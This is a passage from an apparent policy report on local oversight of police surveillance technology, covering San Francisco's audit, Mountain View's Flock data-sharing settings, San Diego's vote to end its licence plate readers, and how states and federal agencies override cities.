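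San José's report on how its gunshot detectors performed in 2023 is much more useful. Of 270 alerts, the city classed 172 as real gunfire, 51 as false, 10 as duplicates and 37 as unknown. False alerts fell from 42 out of 129 before 8 July to 9 out of 141 afterwards. A council member can ask what changed in July and whether it will last. The report doesn't include the number of gunshots the system missed, which is harder to obtain.

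In December 2024 San Francisco replaced its annual reports with a combined report from each department every two years. Departments will spend less time on paperwork considered uninformative, but a problem could now go unreported for two years.

The Controller's auditors work for the city but not for the departments they examine, so they are more independent than Atlanta's police team. They found that the city had approved 53 use policies by August 2024. Of the 31 older technologies that still had none, 22 belonged to the police, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The law lets a department keep using older technology until the Board of Supervisors approves or rejects a policy, so a department loses little by delaying.

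The two figures also leave out a lot of equipment. The district attorney has exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22, by certifying that compliance would obstruct their work. A 2024 ballot measure also lets the police use new technology for a year before they propose a policy, and then keep using it until the Board decides.

San Francisco's law lets departments use unapproved technology in an emergency if they stop within seven days and report to the Board within 60. The auditors found six such reports, all from the police, and two were late, one by 8 days and the other by 45. The police said that one was their first such report and that staff had been unsure whether the law covered the other incident. Both explanations are plausible. More seriously, the auditors could examine only the reports that departments had posted online. The city keeps no central record of emergency uses, so some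 may have gone unreported.

To test whether departments had followed the approval procedures, the auditors used a convenience sample, chosen for practical reasons instead of at random. It covered one technology from each of 11 departments, out of the 22 with approved policies. The 12 annual reports came from a second convenience sample. One empty report is enough to prove that a problem exists, but neither sample can show how common the problem is, because the chosen departments may be better or worse than the rest. Testing one technology per department also gives the police, who have dozens, the same weight as a department with a single camera. The count of 31 missing policies avoids these sampling problems because it comes from the city's inventories, but it is complete only if departments listed everything.

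The auditors blamed much of this on the fact that no single body was responsible for enforcing the whole law. The city's technology committee had no authority to monitor emergency uses or complaints, and it had one employee working on the ordinance, compared with San José's team of five. In September 2025 the city administrator formally put the committee in charge of standards and guidance and promised to decide by June 2026 whether it needed more staff. The Board rejected the auditors' main recommendation, to match oversight to risk, arguing that the committee already did so in practice.

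### How many cities apply their laws

San Francisco at least has an audit. In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws*, Fidler (2020) looked for signs that each of 14 localities was applying its rules. Fidler classed seven as active and four as inactive. Two laws were too new to judge, and Nashville's status was unclear from public documents. The active localities differed in how much they had done. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had approved purchases or policies, demanded revisions and completed annual reports, while San Francisco, Berkeley and Cambridge had so far only produced reports.

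The inactive places (Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs and Palo Alto) were mostly smaller, and Fidler thought they might have bought nothing that needed review. A law can also work by discouraging requests. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns for these laws, reports that Somerville's police withdrew proposals for plate readers and video analytics after the city council pushed back. A lack of recorded approvals is therefore not enough to tell whether a city's law is working.

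These findings are six years old, and later counts show only how many laws have passed, not whether they are applied. S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat* counted at least 25 localities that had some limit on police surveillance or oversight of it by January 2021, though many of the requirements had yet to take full effect. Restore the Fourth lists 19 ordinances that have passed, most recently in Medford, Massachusetts, in 2024. The share of these ordinances that are active today could be higher or lower than the half that Fidler found.

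### Complaints and sanctions

Complaints can reveal misuse that an audit misses, but most people never find out that an officer searched for their car. The complaint procedure can also work against those who do find out. In San Francisco, for example, departments investigate complaints about themselves and disclose the results in their own reports. If a department leaves out a complaint, neither the Board nor the public can know about it.

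Organisations can complain about failures that don't affect one particular person. In June 2023 the advocacy group Secure Justice told San Francisco's police by letter that the department had not submitted the required policies and impact reports on time. The law gives the city 30 days to fix a violation after such a letter. The policies were still missing a year later, and in July 2024 the group took legal action.

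Officers who misuse a system can lose their jobs or face criminal charges. After one Georgia sheriff's office audited its searches and fired deputies, the sheriff criticized the police profession and also criticized Flock for selling a product without enough safeguards (CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*). Both criticisms can be right. Safeguards in the software work even when nobody is checking, whereas firing a deputy deters others only if they expect an audit.

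Other sanctions fall on the city or its prosecutors. Eight of the 14 laws that Fidler reviewed let residents sue in some circumstances, and this was often one of the provisions council members argued about most. Three localities also bar evidence that police gathered in breach of the law, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers. That gives defence lawyers a reason to check how police found their clients. Barring evidence doesn't help someone stalked by an officer, because the officer never meant to bring a case.

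### Mountain View's open settings

Mountain View, California, had strict rules on paper for sharing license plate data. State law forbids police to share the data with agencies outside California, and city policy also required the police department to approve each California agency individually. The department had approved about 75. The first Flock camera went live in August 2024, and the city had 30 by January 2026.

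Two settings in the software overrode these rules. National lookup, which also exposed Lynnwood's cameras, was on from August to November 2024 for what was then Mountain View's only camera. The agencies that searched its data included offices of the federal firearms bureau and an air force base, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). Statewide lookup opened 29 of the 30 cameras to any California agency that had turned on the same feature. It stayed on for 17 months, until police found it and switched it off on 5 January 2026. In the 13 months from December 2024, more than 250 unapproved agencies searched the city's data roughly 600,000 times (Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026)).

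The police had already been auditing the system, but they mostly checked their own officers' searches. They also checked outside access at random intervals and found no violations, and their report to the council does not explain how they missed so many. A later audit of the whole network revealed the settings. The city describes that audit as the department's own initiative, but the police chief, Mike Canfield, told the newspaper that its request for the search records had partly prompted the audit. A records request also exposed the searches in Pflugerville.

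Nobody has established who turned the settings on. The city blames Flock, but a Flock spokesperson replied that the agency always controls its sharing settings (ABC7 News' *Mountain View suspends license plate readers*), and the company told California police that the settings were "fully visible at all times". According to the police report, no one from Flock mentioned or demonstrated either feature during installation. Flock couldn't trace who had turned them on because its software did not log such changes when the first cameras were installed (Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026)).

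In March, Flock Safety took "full accountability" for out-of-state access to several California networks and admitted that gaps in its logs made the cause impossible to find in some cases (*Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California*, 2026). It now keeps a permanent log of every change to sharing settings. Van Pelt, a critic of the company, argues in *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed* that if the cause is unknown, customers cannot have been the only ones in control, and that the FBI's security rules already required such logs. The first argument goes slightly too far, since a police employee could have clicked the wrong box, but without a log Flock can't show that its customers were in control.

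The police were partly to blame, because the statewide setting was on their own administration screen for 17 months and the logs listed agencies they had never approved. Canfield apologised, writing that he had given residents assurances that were "not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice" (Canfield (2026), in *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield*). He turned the cameras off, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract (San José Spotlight (2026)). Records requests later exposed similar sharing in Menlo Park and in Palo Alto, which has had a surveillance ordinance for years (San José Spotlight (2026)).

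### Controls that would have stopped or revealed it

Some fairly simple controls would have protected Mountain View, and most of them cost little.

| Control | Likely effect in Mountain View | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The software admits only agencies on the city's approved list | Stops searches by the 250 unapproved agencies | Approved agencies that search for someone else |
| Two named employees must approve any change in sharing | Stops an accidental click by city staff | Changes by the company, unless the rule binds it too |
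| An unapproved agency attempts a search before launch | Reveals both settings in August 2024 | Settings that change later |
| The software logs each change of settings and alerts the city | Shows who made a change, and when | Alerts that nobody reads |
| Staff compare outside searches with the approved list every month | Reveals the statewide searches within weeks | Searches missing from the company's log |

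The last control takes the least work because it only requires comparing two lists of agency names. Any name on the first list but not the second is a problem.

None of these controls deals with an approved agency that passes data on. One of Mountain View's approved partners was the El Cajon police department. The state attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing license plate data with more than 100 agencies outside California. El Cajon searched Mountain View's data about 7,000 times in 13 months. Mountain View removed El Cajon from its list of partners only after the newspaper asked, so a city needs to review its list as well as enforce it.

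### Terms to put in the contract

A use policy binds city staff, so rules for the company have to go in the contract. The contract can forbid the company to give anyone access to the data without the city's written consent and require it to report unauthorised access promptly. Prompt reporting matters because a company with many customers may notice a problem before the city does. Van Pelt quotes a November 2025 statement in which Santa Cruz's police chief told the city council that Flock had identified a fault in its national search tool. Canfield said that Flock never told Mountain View that its national setting had been on.

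A city with stricter rules than its state has to write them into the contract. The changes Flock listed for California in 2025 blocked data sharing outside the state, which California law prohibits. They did not stop unapproved agencies within California, which continued to search Mountain View's cameras until January. Councils have some bargaining power before they sign. Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* reports that Dunwoody, Georgia, delayed its vote on Flock twice and won additional safeguards before renewing.

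A city should delete images of ordinary drivers quickly, so that nobody can search them later, but keep the logs for years. Flock had not kept the records that would have shown whether the 2024 federal searches found any Mountain View drivers, so the city will probably never know.

Berkeley's Police Accountability Board proposed requiring the city's consent for software changes. That would not have been enough in Mountain View, because both settings were already on when the first camera went live. The contract can also require the company, when it installs the system, to list every feature that affects access, including those that are switched off. Mountain View's police recommended that a city test permissions and logs against its policy and appoint a dedicated auditor before it launches a complex system.

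Secrecy clauses can defeat all the other terms. Fidler's *Local Police Surveillance* (2020) describes the terms Baltimore's police accepted to obtain cell-site simulators, which locate mobile phones by imitating a phone mast. The police agreed not to give any information about the equipment in court beyond the evidence it produced, and to warn the FBI if a judge or prosecutor might reveal more. Prosecutors there dropped a case rather than explain how police had obtained crucial information. In Tallahassee, a defendant's lawyers learned about the device six years after the arrest.

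A company can have good reasons to keep its source code or an unfixed security flaw secret, but it has much less reason to hide error rates, search logs or contract terms from the council that pays for the system. A city can limit confidentiality to a short list of technical details and state that nothing in the contract prevents disclosure to a court, an auditor or the council.

When Fidler checked, only Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs banned non-disclosure agreements with vendors, while Seattle and Berkeley required the city to publish them. Fidler found no sign that anyone was applying the law in four places, including Lawrence and Yellow Springs, so only Oakland had both a ban and an active process. A year later, the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* still found only three jurisdictions with a ban. Fidler thought advocates should concentrate on this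 gap because a city council can put such a clause in a contract, while a court applying the Fourth Amendment cannot.

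## Deciding whether to end or continue a system

When an audit or a records request reveals misuse, a council has to decide whether to tighten the rules or end the system. San Diego has faced this decision twice over streetlight cameras. It switched off one network in 2020, before it had a surveillance ordinance, and withdrew approval for a second in November 2026, under one. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of what such a law adds to ordinary political pressure.

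### The first streetlight cameras

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on cameras and sensors in its streetlights. The city's sustainability department had proposed them to track traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realise that some 3,000 streetlights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA. PANA works with immigrants and refugees and campaigned against the cameras.

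In 2018 police began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a deadly shooting at a restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and prosecutors later used that footage to convict the deputy. Residents had been told about traffic sensors, and many objected when they learned that police were using the footage. Privacy, civil rights and immigrant groups joined with technology experts to form the TRUST SD Coalition. Public pressure led the city to turn off the whole camera system by late summer 2020, without a surveillance ordinance.

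### What the ordinance changed

The coalition then pushed for a law, and the council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. It requires the council to approve a use policy for each surveillance technology and to reconsider the technology every year. Staff also need new approval to use a system for a new purpose. That rule would have covered the police's move from traffic data to criminal investigations in 2018. KPBS's *San Diego City Council finalizes surveillance technology ordinance* reported that the police union didn't oppose community input but expected the paperwork to take officers off the street. At the police chief's request, the law exempted officers assigned to federal task forces.

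The union was at least right about the volume of work. The ordinance gave departments one year to get their existing technology approved. They identified hundreds of items in that time, but none reached the council. In July 2023 the mayor, Todd Gloria, proposed removing the deadline. Advocates proposed a three-year extension instead, and the council adopted it unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology*. The advocates' organising kept a deadline in the law, but the extension let departments use older equipment without review until September 2026.

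The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) amended the law again. Staff no longer had to notify the city's Privacy Advisory Board before applying for a grant, but the council still had to approve any use of the money. The amended law exempts technology used for internal investigations of city employees, and software that police use to analyse data from approved systems. Both exemptions later became relevant to the city's dealings with Flock.

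### Approving a second network

In August 2023, nearly three years after the shutdown, the council approved cameras (by 7 votes to 2) and licence plate readers (by 6 to 3) on 500 streetlights. The Privacy Advisory Board had advised against the programme in June. Council member Vivian Moreno voted for the cameras but against the readers, because immigration authorities might get the data (Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023)).

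This time the public knew about the cameras before the police started using them, and the council limited storage to 15 days for video and 30 days for plate data. The majority argued that the city had followed its surveillance policy and that the policy was working, so the ordinance also made it easier to vote yes, as critics of oversight laws have long predicted.

San Diego signed a contract with the streetlight company Ubicquia without competitive bids, and Flock Safety supplied the license plate readers under an addendum. By February 2024, more than 100 cameras were running under an agreement that City of San Diego (2024) described as lasting five years.

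### From a 5–3 vote to a 7–0 vote

At the annual review in late 2025, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the city stop using plate readers until the police made several changes. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025) called for a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy and that no undisclosed outsiders had seen the data. The board also wanted a qualified person to review Flock's security audits, a proper response to residents' complaints, and a clear division of duties between the police and the city's IT department. These measures would have cost little compared with a network of 500 cameras. A week later, the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice.

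In December the full council voted 5 to 3 to keep the license plate readers, after nearly six hours of comment and debate. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that hundreds of people came and most opposed the readers. Tamrat reported in the San Diego Voice and Viewpoint that sixty-three organisations had signed a letter against the readers the week before.

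The next day two council leaders asked the police to look for other vendors. In *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, LaCava and Lee (2025) cited a "significant shift at the federal level" since the city signed the contract in 2023. Moreno had warned a year before the 2024 presidential election that immigration authorities might obtain plate data, and the election made that possibility much more worrying.

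Opposition grew through 2026. In April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that police had signed for another Flock platform, Flock Nova, without public review. Police said the platform was exempt, probably relying on the exemption for software that analyses data from approved systems. In August the local ACLU branch gathered signatures for a petition before a committee hearing. On 13 October council member Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers in 2025, said he opposed the contract, giving opponents a majority (McWhinney's *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (2026)). A week later the council's budget committee voted to end the contract, though the mayor could still veto a decision by the full council (Bowen's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026)).

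An allegation of misuse followed, which NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) describes in two ways. In one, an officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. In the other, internal investigators used them to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The second version is more detailed and fits better with the police's reply that internal affairs had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations and that department rules allowed this.

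If the second version is right, the search that caused the scandal may not have broken any rule. The ordinance exempts surveillance technology used to investigate city employees, and does not explicitly limit the technology to that use. But the victim was a member of the public, and the exemption gives no obvious reason to track her. Better compliance might not have prevented the search, because the people who ran it thought they were complying.

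Two more supporters of the readers, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, changed sides, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. The council president moved the annual review from December to an earlier date, and the mayor announced he would not veto the result. On 16 November the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police's permission to use the readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, but kept dozens of other police technologies.

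Campaigners and the national political climate had produced a majority against the readers a month before the allegation became public. The allegation made that majority large enough to override a veto and brought the vote forward by a few weeks. Local elections seem to have mattered less, since the three members who publicly switched were all on the council in 2025, when they voted for the readers.

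The ordinance gave opponents a regular chance to use that majority. At each annual review, the council can keep, change or rescind a use policy without proving that the vendor broke the contract. San Diego's five-year agreement still had about two years to run. Flock's draft contract with Berkeley would have made such an early exit much harder.

### Taking a system out of service

After a city votes to end a system, it still has to shut the system down. The day after San Diego's vote, KPBS reported that the cameras remained (*City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026). The city had yet to notify the companies, close accounts, deal with the stored data and take down the equipment.

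In Grass Valley, California, police announced in August that they would stop using plate readers, and took the cameras down. A utility crew then put some of them back up. Flock, the camera company, said it had not finished processing the cancellation, so its maintenance system registered the missing cameras as broken and ordered replacements (CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*). The police said they had sent notice by email and certified mail but received no answer. A city should therefore get the company to confirm the end date in writing and cancel maintenance orders before anyone removes the cameras.

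**Access.** By noon on the day after the vote, every San Diego police officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. That stopped the department's own searches, but closing officers' accounts doesn't stop cameras from recording or outside agencies from searching the recordings. Flock confirmed three days later that it had deactivated its services in the city. Other cities have had more trouble. *Flock cameras remained active in two cities* (2025), by the campaign site Ban the Cams, reports that Eugene, Oregon, found cameras still active weeks after ordering them off. Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract after discovering that Flock had installed new cameras and had not fully deactivated the old ones. A city should check the cameras itself after a shutdown instead of relying on the company's confirmation.

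**Data and evidence.** San Diego kept the records police had already saved as evidence and arranged for Flock to delete the rest. Since the city stored plate data for only 30 days, police lost at most a month of records. A council could still give prosecutors and defence lawyers a short period to request records they need, because a plate reading can also show that a suspect was somewhere else.

Cities should keep the search logs, however. Campillo demanded an audit of how the police had used the readers, which requires a record of who searched for what. Cities also have little way of checking that a company has deleted the images. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board warned in 2025 that nobody could independently confirm who had access to the data on the cloud servers, and asked Flock for a signed statement instead. A similar statement about deletion, covering backup copies, would at least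 give the city something to enforce, though it would not recover copies that other agencies had already downloaded.

Flock said it did not own the cameras in San Diego and that Ubicquia was responsible for removing them. Police said Ubicquia would do this at no cost to the city. Crews were due to start on 7 December (FlockAware, *San Diego begins removing Flock cameras*, 2026) and finish by 1 February (Ludy, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*, 2026).

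Removing cameras matters even when they are off, because under San Diego's exigent-use clause police could quickly reactivate a network that is still in place. But they must report the use immediately and stop when the emergency ends. Residents can also sue if the city uses surveillance technology on them in serious breach of the ordinance, although the city first gets 30 days to correct the violation.

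### Keeping out a replacement

How easily a similar product can return depends on whether the council ended only the contract or also withdrew authorisation for the technology. Once San Diego's council has approved a use policy, the city can sign contracts without further public review unless a new contract would expand what the technology can do. If the council had ended only the Flock contract and kept its plate reader policy, the police could probably have bought readers from another company without a new hearing. Because the council withdrew authorisation for the technology itself, any replacement needs a new impact report, advisory board review and council vote.

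The 5–2 vote on the streetlight cameras closed another route. According to OB Rag's *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025), the readers and cameras came as a package, and turning off the readers alone would have saved no money. It would also have left 500 cameras in place, and other software could later have read plates from their video. The council would have had to approve this new use unless the police treated the software as exempt, as they did with Flock Nova. Closing this gap would require amending the exemption.

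No vote can bind a future council. San Diego approved a new network just under three years after it switched off the previous one.

Other cities have deliberately left room for a replacement. Santa Cruz, California, voted 6 to 1 to end its Flock contract but remained open to another supplier (Santa Cruz Local (2026)). That makes sense if the council objects to how Flock handles data, but much less if it objects to recording every driver, since a competitor's cameras would do the same.

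### Counting cancellations

San Diego appears to be the largest city to have shut off its network of mounted plate readers, but it is only one of Flock's thousands of customers. The most detailed tally comes from Secure Justice, the advocacy group that took legal action over San Francisco's missing policies. In late August 2026, it counted 165 cities and counties that had dropped Flock that year, 90 of them in August, and 214 since 2021 (TechSpot, 2026). The total by December was higher because the count predates the decisions in San Diego and Columbia.

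Flock replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. It published neither number but said more than 5,000 communities used its products. If it had counted the same 165 departures as Secure Justice, it would have gained about 1,650 cities in eight months, roughly a third of the communities it claimed. Flock and Secure Justice are probably counting different things, although growth that fast is possible. "Non-renewals" could leave out contracts that cities ended early, and Flock did not explain what makes a partnership new. The number of communities also depends on the definition, since BGR had reported more than 12,000.

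The figures also give a city with two cameras the same weight as one with 500, and they don't show whether a city stopped using plate readers. The cases in the table come from Fortune (2026) for Los Angeles, Enlace Latino NC (2026) for Asheville, FlockAware for Fresno, and the council records for Berkeley.

| City | Decision in 2026 | Did Flock lose the contract? | Did the city give up plate readers? |
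|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Withdrew approval for readers and streetlight cameras | Yes | Yes |
| Los Angeles | Police did not immediately renew with Flock but had agreements for plate data from Axon and Motorola | Yes, for the time being | No |
| Fresno, California | Chose Axon's readers, which stay off until staff present a privacy policy | Yes | Only until the new ones start |
| Asheville, North Carolina | Ended the contract for 11 cameras, three months after approving a real-time intelligence facility | Yes | It gave up those 11 |
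| Berkeley, California | Refused Flock's larger package but extended the existing readers for a year | No | No |

Flock lost contracts in the first four cities, but a count of cities that reduced their use of plate readers would leave out Los Angeles and probably Fresno. Some tallies also include places that never had a system. KPBS's figure of 20 for 2025, for example, covers places that voted to "disable, reject or terminate" Flock's technology.

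The cancellations are a fast-growing movement, but the 165 are only about 3% of the communities that Flock says it serves. They may matter more than that share suggests, because police value the system partly for the other agencies' cameras they can search, and each departure makes the network a little less useful to those who remain. Round Rock's police chief had said that the city would keep its readers unless the council decided otherwise, but the department stopped using them on 3 December. According to FlockAware, the department's reasons included a fall in the number of participating agencies, an expiring grant and a pending state bill.

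Pressure from departing customers may also benefit cities that stay. Flock's chief executive said in August that the company would cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, though it did not say cancellations were the reason.

### The case for keeping the cameras

Before Campillo changed sides, he defended plate readers for much the same reasons as council members elsewhere. In December 2025 he called getting rid of them "short-sighted" and said that San Diego had one of the strongest use policies for the technology. He argued that fear of misuse should not make already worried communities less safe. Every San Diego council member accepted that plate readers help police, including Sean Elo-Rivera, who had opposed them since 2023. They disagreed about whether that help justified recording everyone and whether the city could trust Flock.

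The police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations since 2024, leading to more than 420 arrests and the recovery of about 440 stolen vehicles. The stolen property was worth $5.8 million, while installing, activating and relocating the streetlight equipment had cost about $3.5 million. The network looks like a reasonable purchase on these figures, but they leave out running costs and include some vehicles that police would have found anyway. The Privacy Advisory Board pointed out that such numbers need context. For instance, the police reported that the readers had assisted in 11 homicide cases but did not give the total number of homicides.

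In March 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to keep the city's Flock cameras but scale back parts of the system (KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026)). Mayor Matt Mahan argued that safeguards would let the police continue using the technology for its intended purpose (ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage* (2026)). San José is better placed than most cities to make this work because it has a privacy office that can check whether the police follow the new rules. San Diego's board complained that its city had no professional privacy staff.

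Dunwoody, Georgia, also decided to continue, with the safeguards it had won by delaying its vote. A company makes such concessions only if it believes the council might leave, so cancellations elsewhere probably strengthened Dunwoody's position. Seattle expanded its police camera system in 2026 under Mayor Katie Wilson, even though its surveillance ordinance is one of the country's oldest.

Whether a system is worth repairing depends largely on what went wrong. If officers ran improper searches, a city can discipline them, store data for less time and audit more often. If the company gave outsiders access without the city's knowledge, as Mountain View's police alleged, new rules for officers won't help, and the city has to decide whether it can still believe what the company says.

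In 2025, San Diego's board recommended a middle course, which was to suspend the system until the police and the vendor meet stated conditions. Berkeley did nearly the opposite, keeping its readers running for a year while staff assess them. A suspension gives the police a strong reason to make the changes quickly, but a useful tool may sit idle in the meantime. If the system keeps running, drivers bear the burden of any delay.

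### What happens to crime afterwards

A council considering removing plate readers would want to know whether police solve fewer crimes without them. There appears to be no published study of crime rates, or of the share of reported crimes that police solve, after a city removed its readers. Most removals are less than a year old, and a city that ends a programme has little reason to pay for research on it.

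Figures from before and after the cameras went up are no substitute. San Diego's police reported that vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024, the first year of the readers. This comparison has the same weakness as Berkeley's figures on robberies, and the cameras were only partly installed in early 2024. If thefts rise in 2027, supporters of the readers may use equally weak evidence to blame the council.

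San Diego could produce better evidence. It shut off 500 cameras within a few days, while nearby cities such as Chula Vista and Escondido had their own readers. Researchers could compare changes in clearance rates for car theft and robbery in San Diego and its neighbours, starting several years before the shutdown. The comparison would be imperfect, because stolen cars cross city boundaries and a neighbour's reader may detect one taken in San Diego. Researchers would also need consistent records of opened and solved cases, which the Privacy Advisory Board had asked the police for in 2025.

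## Where a city's legal authority ends

San Diego's council could take plate readers away from its own police in November 2026, but it had no authority over the readers in neighbouring Chula Vista and Escondido. Cities are also limited because states can take away their powers and because much of the AI in public places belongs to somebody else.

### Powers that come from the state

The US Constitution doesn't mention cities, so an American city has only the powers its state gives it. In states with home rule, such as California, a city can generally pass laws on local matters as long as they don't conflict with state law. Virginia's courts instead follow Dillon's rule, under which a city has only the powers the state has granted expressly or by clear implication. A Virginia city that copied Oakland's surveillance ordinance might exceed its powers, although its council could still refuse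 to pay for a system.

A city's charter divides the city's powers between the council, the mayor and the departments. New York City's council has no vote on police technology because, as Restore the Fourth explains, the charter doesn't give it the authority to refuse. Wording the surveillance law differently could not have solved that. New York would probably have to change its charter, and a change that curtails the mayor's powers needs a referendum.

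### How a state can override its cities

Preemption takes three main forms. A legislature can forbid local rules on a subject outright. It can pass a law that overrides any local rule contradicting it. Or it can regulate a subject so thoroughly that a court concludes there is no room for local rules. A city attorney can identify the first kind by reading the statute, but whether the third applies depends on a judge's interpretation.

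Rubinstein argued in 2018 that preemption is much less of an obstacle to local privacy law than people might think, and that the states are a bigger threat than Congress. States have become more active since then. In September 2023, 23 states had plate reader laws, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Bill introduced to regulate Flock automatic license plate reader cameras* (2026). By November 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures listed at least 28, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*. The two counts may use different definitions.

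Some of these laws help cautious cities. Washington's Senate Bill 6002, signed in March 2026, limits plate readers, with some exceptions, to purposes such as investigating serious crimes and finding stolen cars or missing people. Police must delete the data after 21 days unless they need it as evidence, and may share it only in court proceedings (Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026)). According to the American Immigration Council, the law also bans use for immigration enforcement and requires a warrant to get plate data from private vendors. The 21-day limit is a maximum, so it doesn't stop a city from deleting its data sooner, such as after seven days. The ACLU of Washington called the limit a compromise, only slightly shorter than the usual 30 days.

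The Code of Virginia restricts every local police agency to a list of purposes for using plate readers, and officers must enter the information needed for an audit trail before they can search the system. These rules apply even where the local council has never discussed plate readers.

Most state bills on license plate readers fail. Legislators in at least 16 states introduced one in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one (WTOP, *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader*, 2025). California's governor vetoed a bill in October 2025, and another died in 2026. LAist's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) counts five failures in the state. In Colorado, a bill that would have required a warrant to search historical plate data stalled in April, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). Cities in these states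 remain free to act on their own.

A state can also use its rights as a landowner to override cities. On 31 August 2026, Florida's transport department revoked every permit it had given local police for plate readers beside state highways, citing reported misuse and privacy concerns. Agencies had 30 days to remove the cameras before the department did so itself, according to ABC News' *Florida to remove all Flock cameras from state highway roads* (2026). Miami Beach's mayor warned that the short deadline could harm criminal investigations, and Flock asked for regulation instead of removal (The Dispute Index's *Was Florida right to remove license-plate readers from state highway rights-of-way?* (2026)). Privacy campaigners welcomed the order, but it took the decision away from local councils, as a ban on surveillance ordinances would have. Cities can still put readers on their own streets,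 although in many towns the main road is a state highway.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute broadly preempted state or local AI laws. Attempts to override these laws have come mainly from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation.

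The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. This is true of an order alone, since only a statute, a valid regulation or a court can displace a state law. But legal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it in May before any court had decided. EPIC said the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

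The proposals in Congress mostly concern companies that develop AI. One draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), while the FRONTIER Act would let states keep their rules for organisations that deploy AI and their control over state purchasing. A city that decides which cameras its police may use is a buyer and user, so neither bill seems aimed at surveillance ordinances. City lawyers would still want the final text to mention local purchasing too.

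If a city ordinance ordered every maker of plate readers to test its software for errors, a company could argue that the city was regulating developers. The city could avoid much of that risk by requiring the same test in its own contracts, because courts generally give governments more freedom when they buy than when they regulate. Contract terms offer little protection against the state, which can tell its cities how to spend their money.

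### County officers in San Francisco

A council's authority also stops at officers who have their own legal powers. San Francisco is both a city and a county, and in California the district attorney and the sheriff are county officers. State law forbids local legislators to interfere with how these officers investigate and prosecute crime. The surveillance ordinance therefore let them exempt technologies by sending a letter, and the district attorney exempted 26 and the sheriff 22.

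According to the letters, impact reports and use policies would help criminals avoid detection. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that whether a device needs review depends on who owns it, not on the risk it poses. The sheriff can use GPS trackers without review, while the police and probation departments need an approved policy to use them. Both exempt offices list facial recognition software, which the city otherwise largely forbids.

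Some of that secrecy may be justified, but the letters cover whole technologies, including the sheriff's body-worn cameras, which are not secret. The auditors suggested a narrower approach that would let the offices keep sensitive parts of their use plans and monitoring reports confidential but still require them to write both. This would need a change in the law. The Board of Supervisors also has strong influence over both offices because California's Government Code preserves its authority over their budgets.

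### Proposition E

Voters can override a council too. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which loosened the city's surveillance ordinance for the police. The department no longer needs an approved policy for body-worn cameras or for drones in vehicle pursuits, and the police chief alone can now authorise public surveillance cameras. The measure's purpose was to reduce paperwork so the police could work more efficiently.

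The measure also created the year-long trials of new technology, which can continue until the Board votes on a policy, so a trial could last much longer than a year. The Board took until July 2021 to adopt its first policy after the original ordinance passed in June 2019. At that pace, a system the police switched on in January 2027 could still be running without a policy in 2030.

Here residents voted for less oversight, and the Board can't simply reverse them, because local legislators in California generally cannot amend an ordinance that voters adopted unless the measure allows it. A city that wants to permit trials could make each one end automatically on a fixed date unless the council has approved a policy by then. It could also publish the start date and location of every trial, so that residents don't first hear of a system a year after it began monitoring them.

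### Federal agents and neighbouring cities

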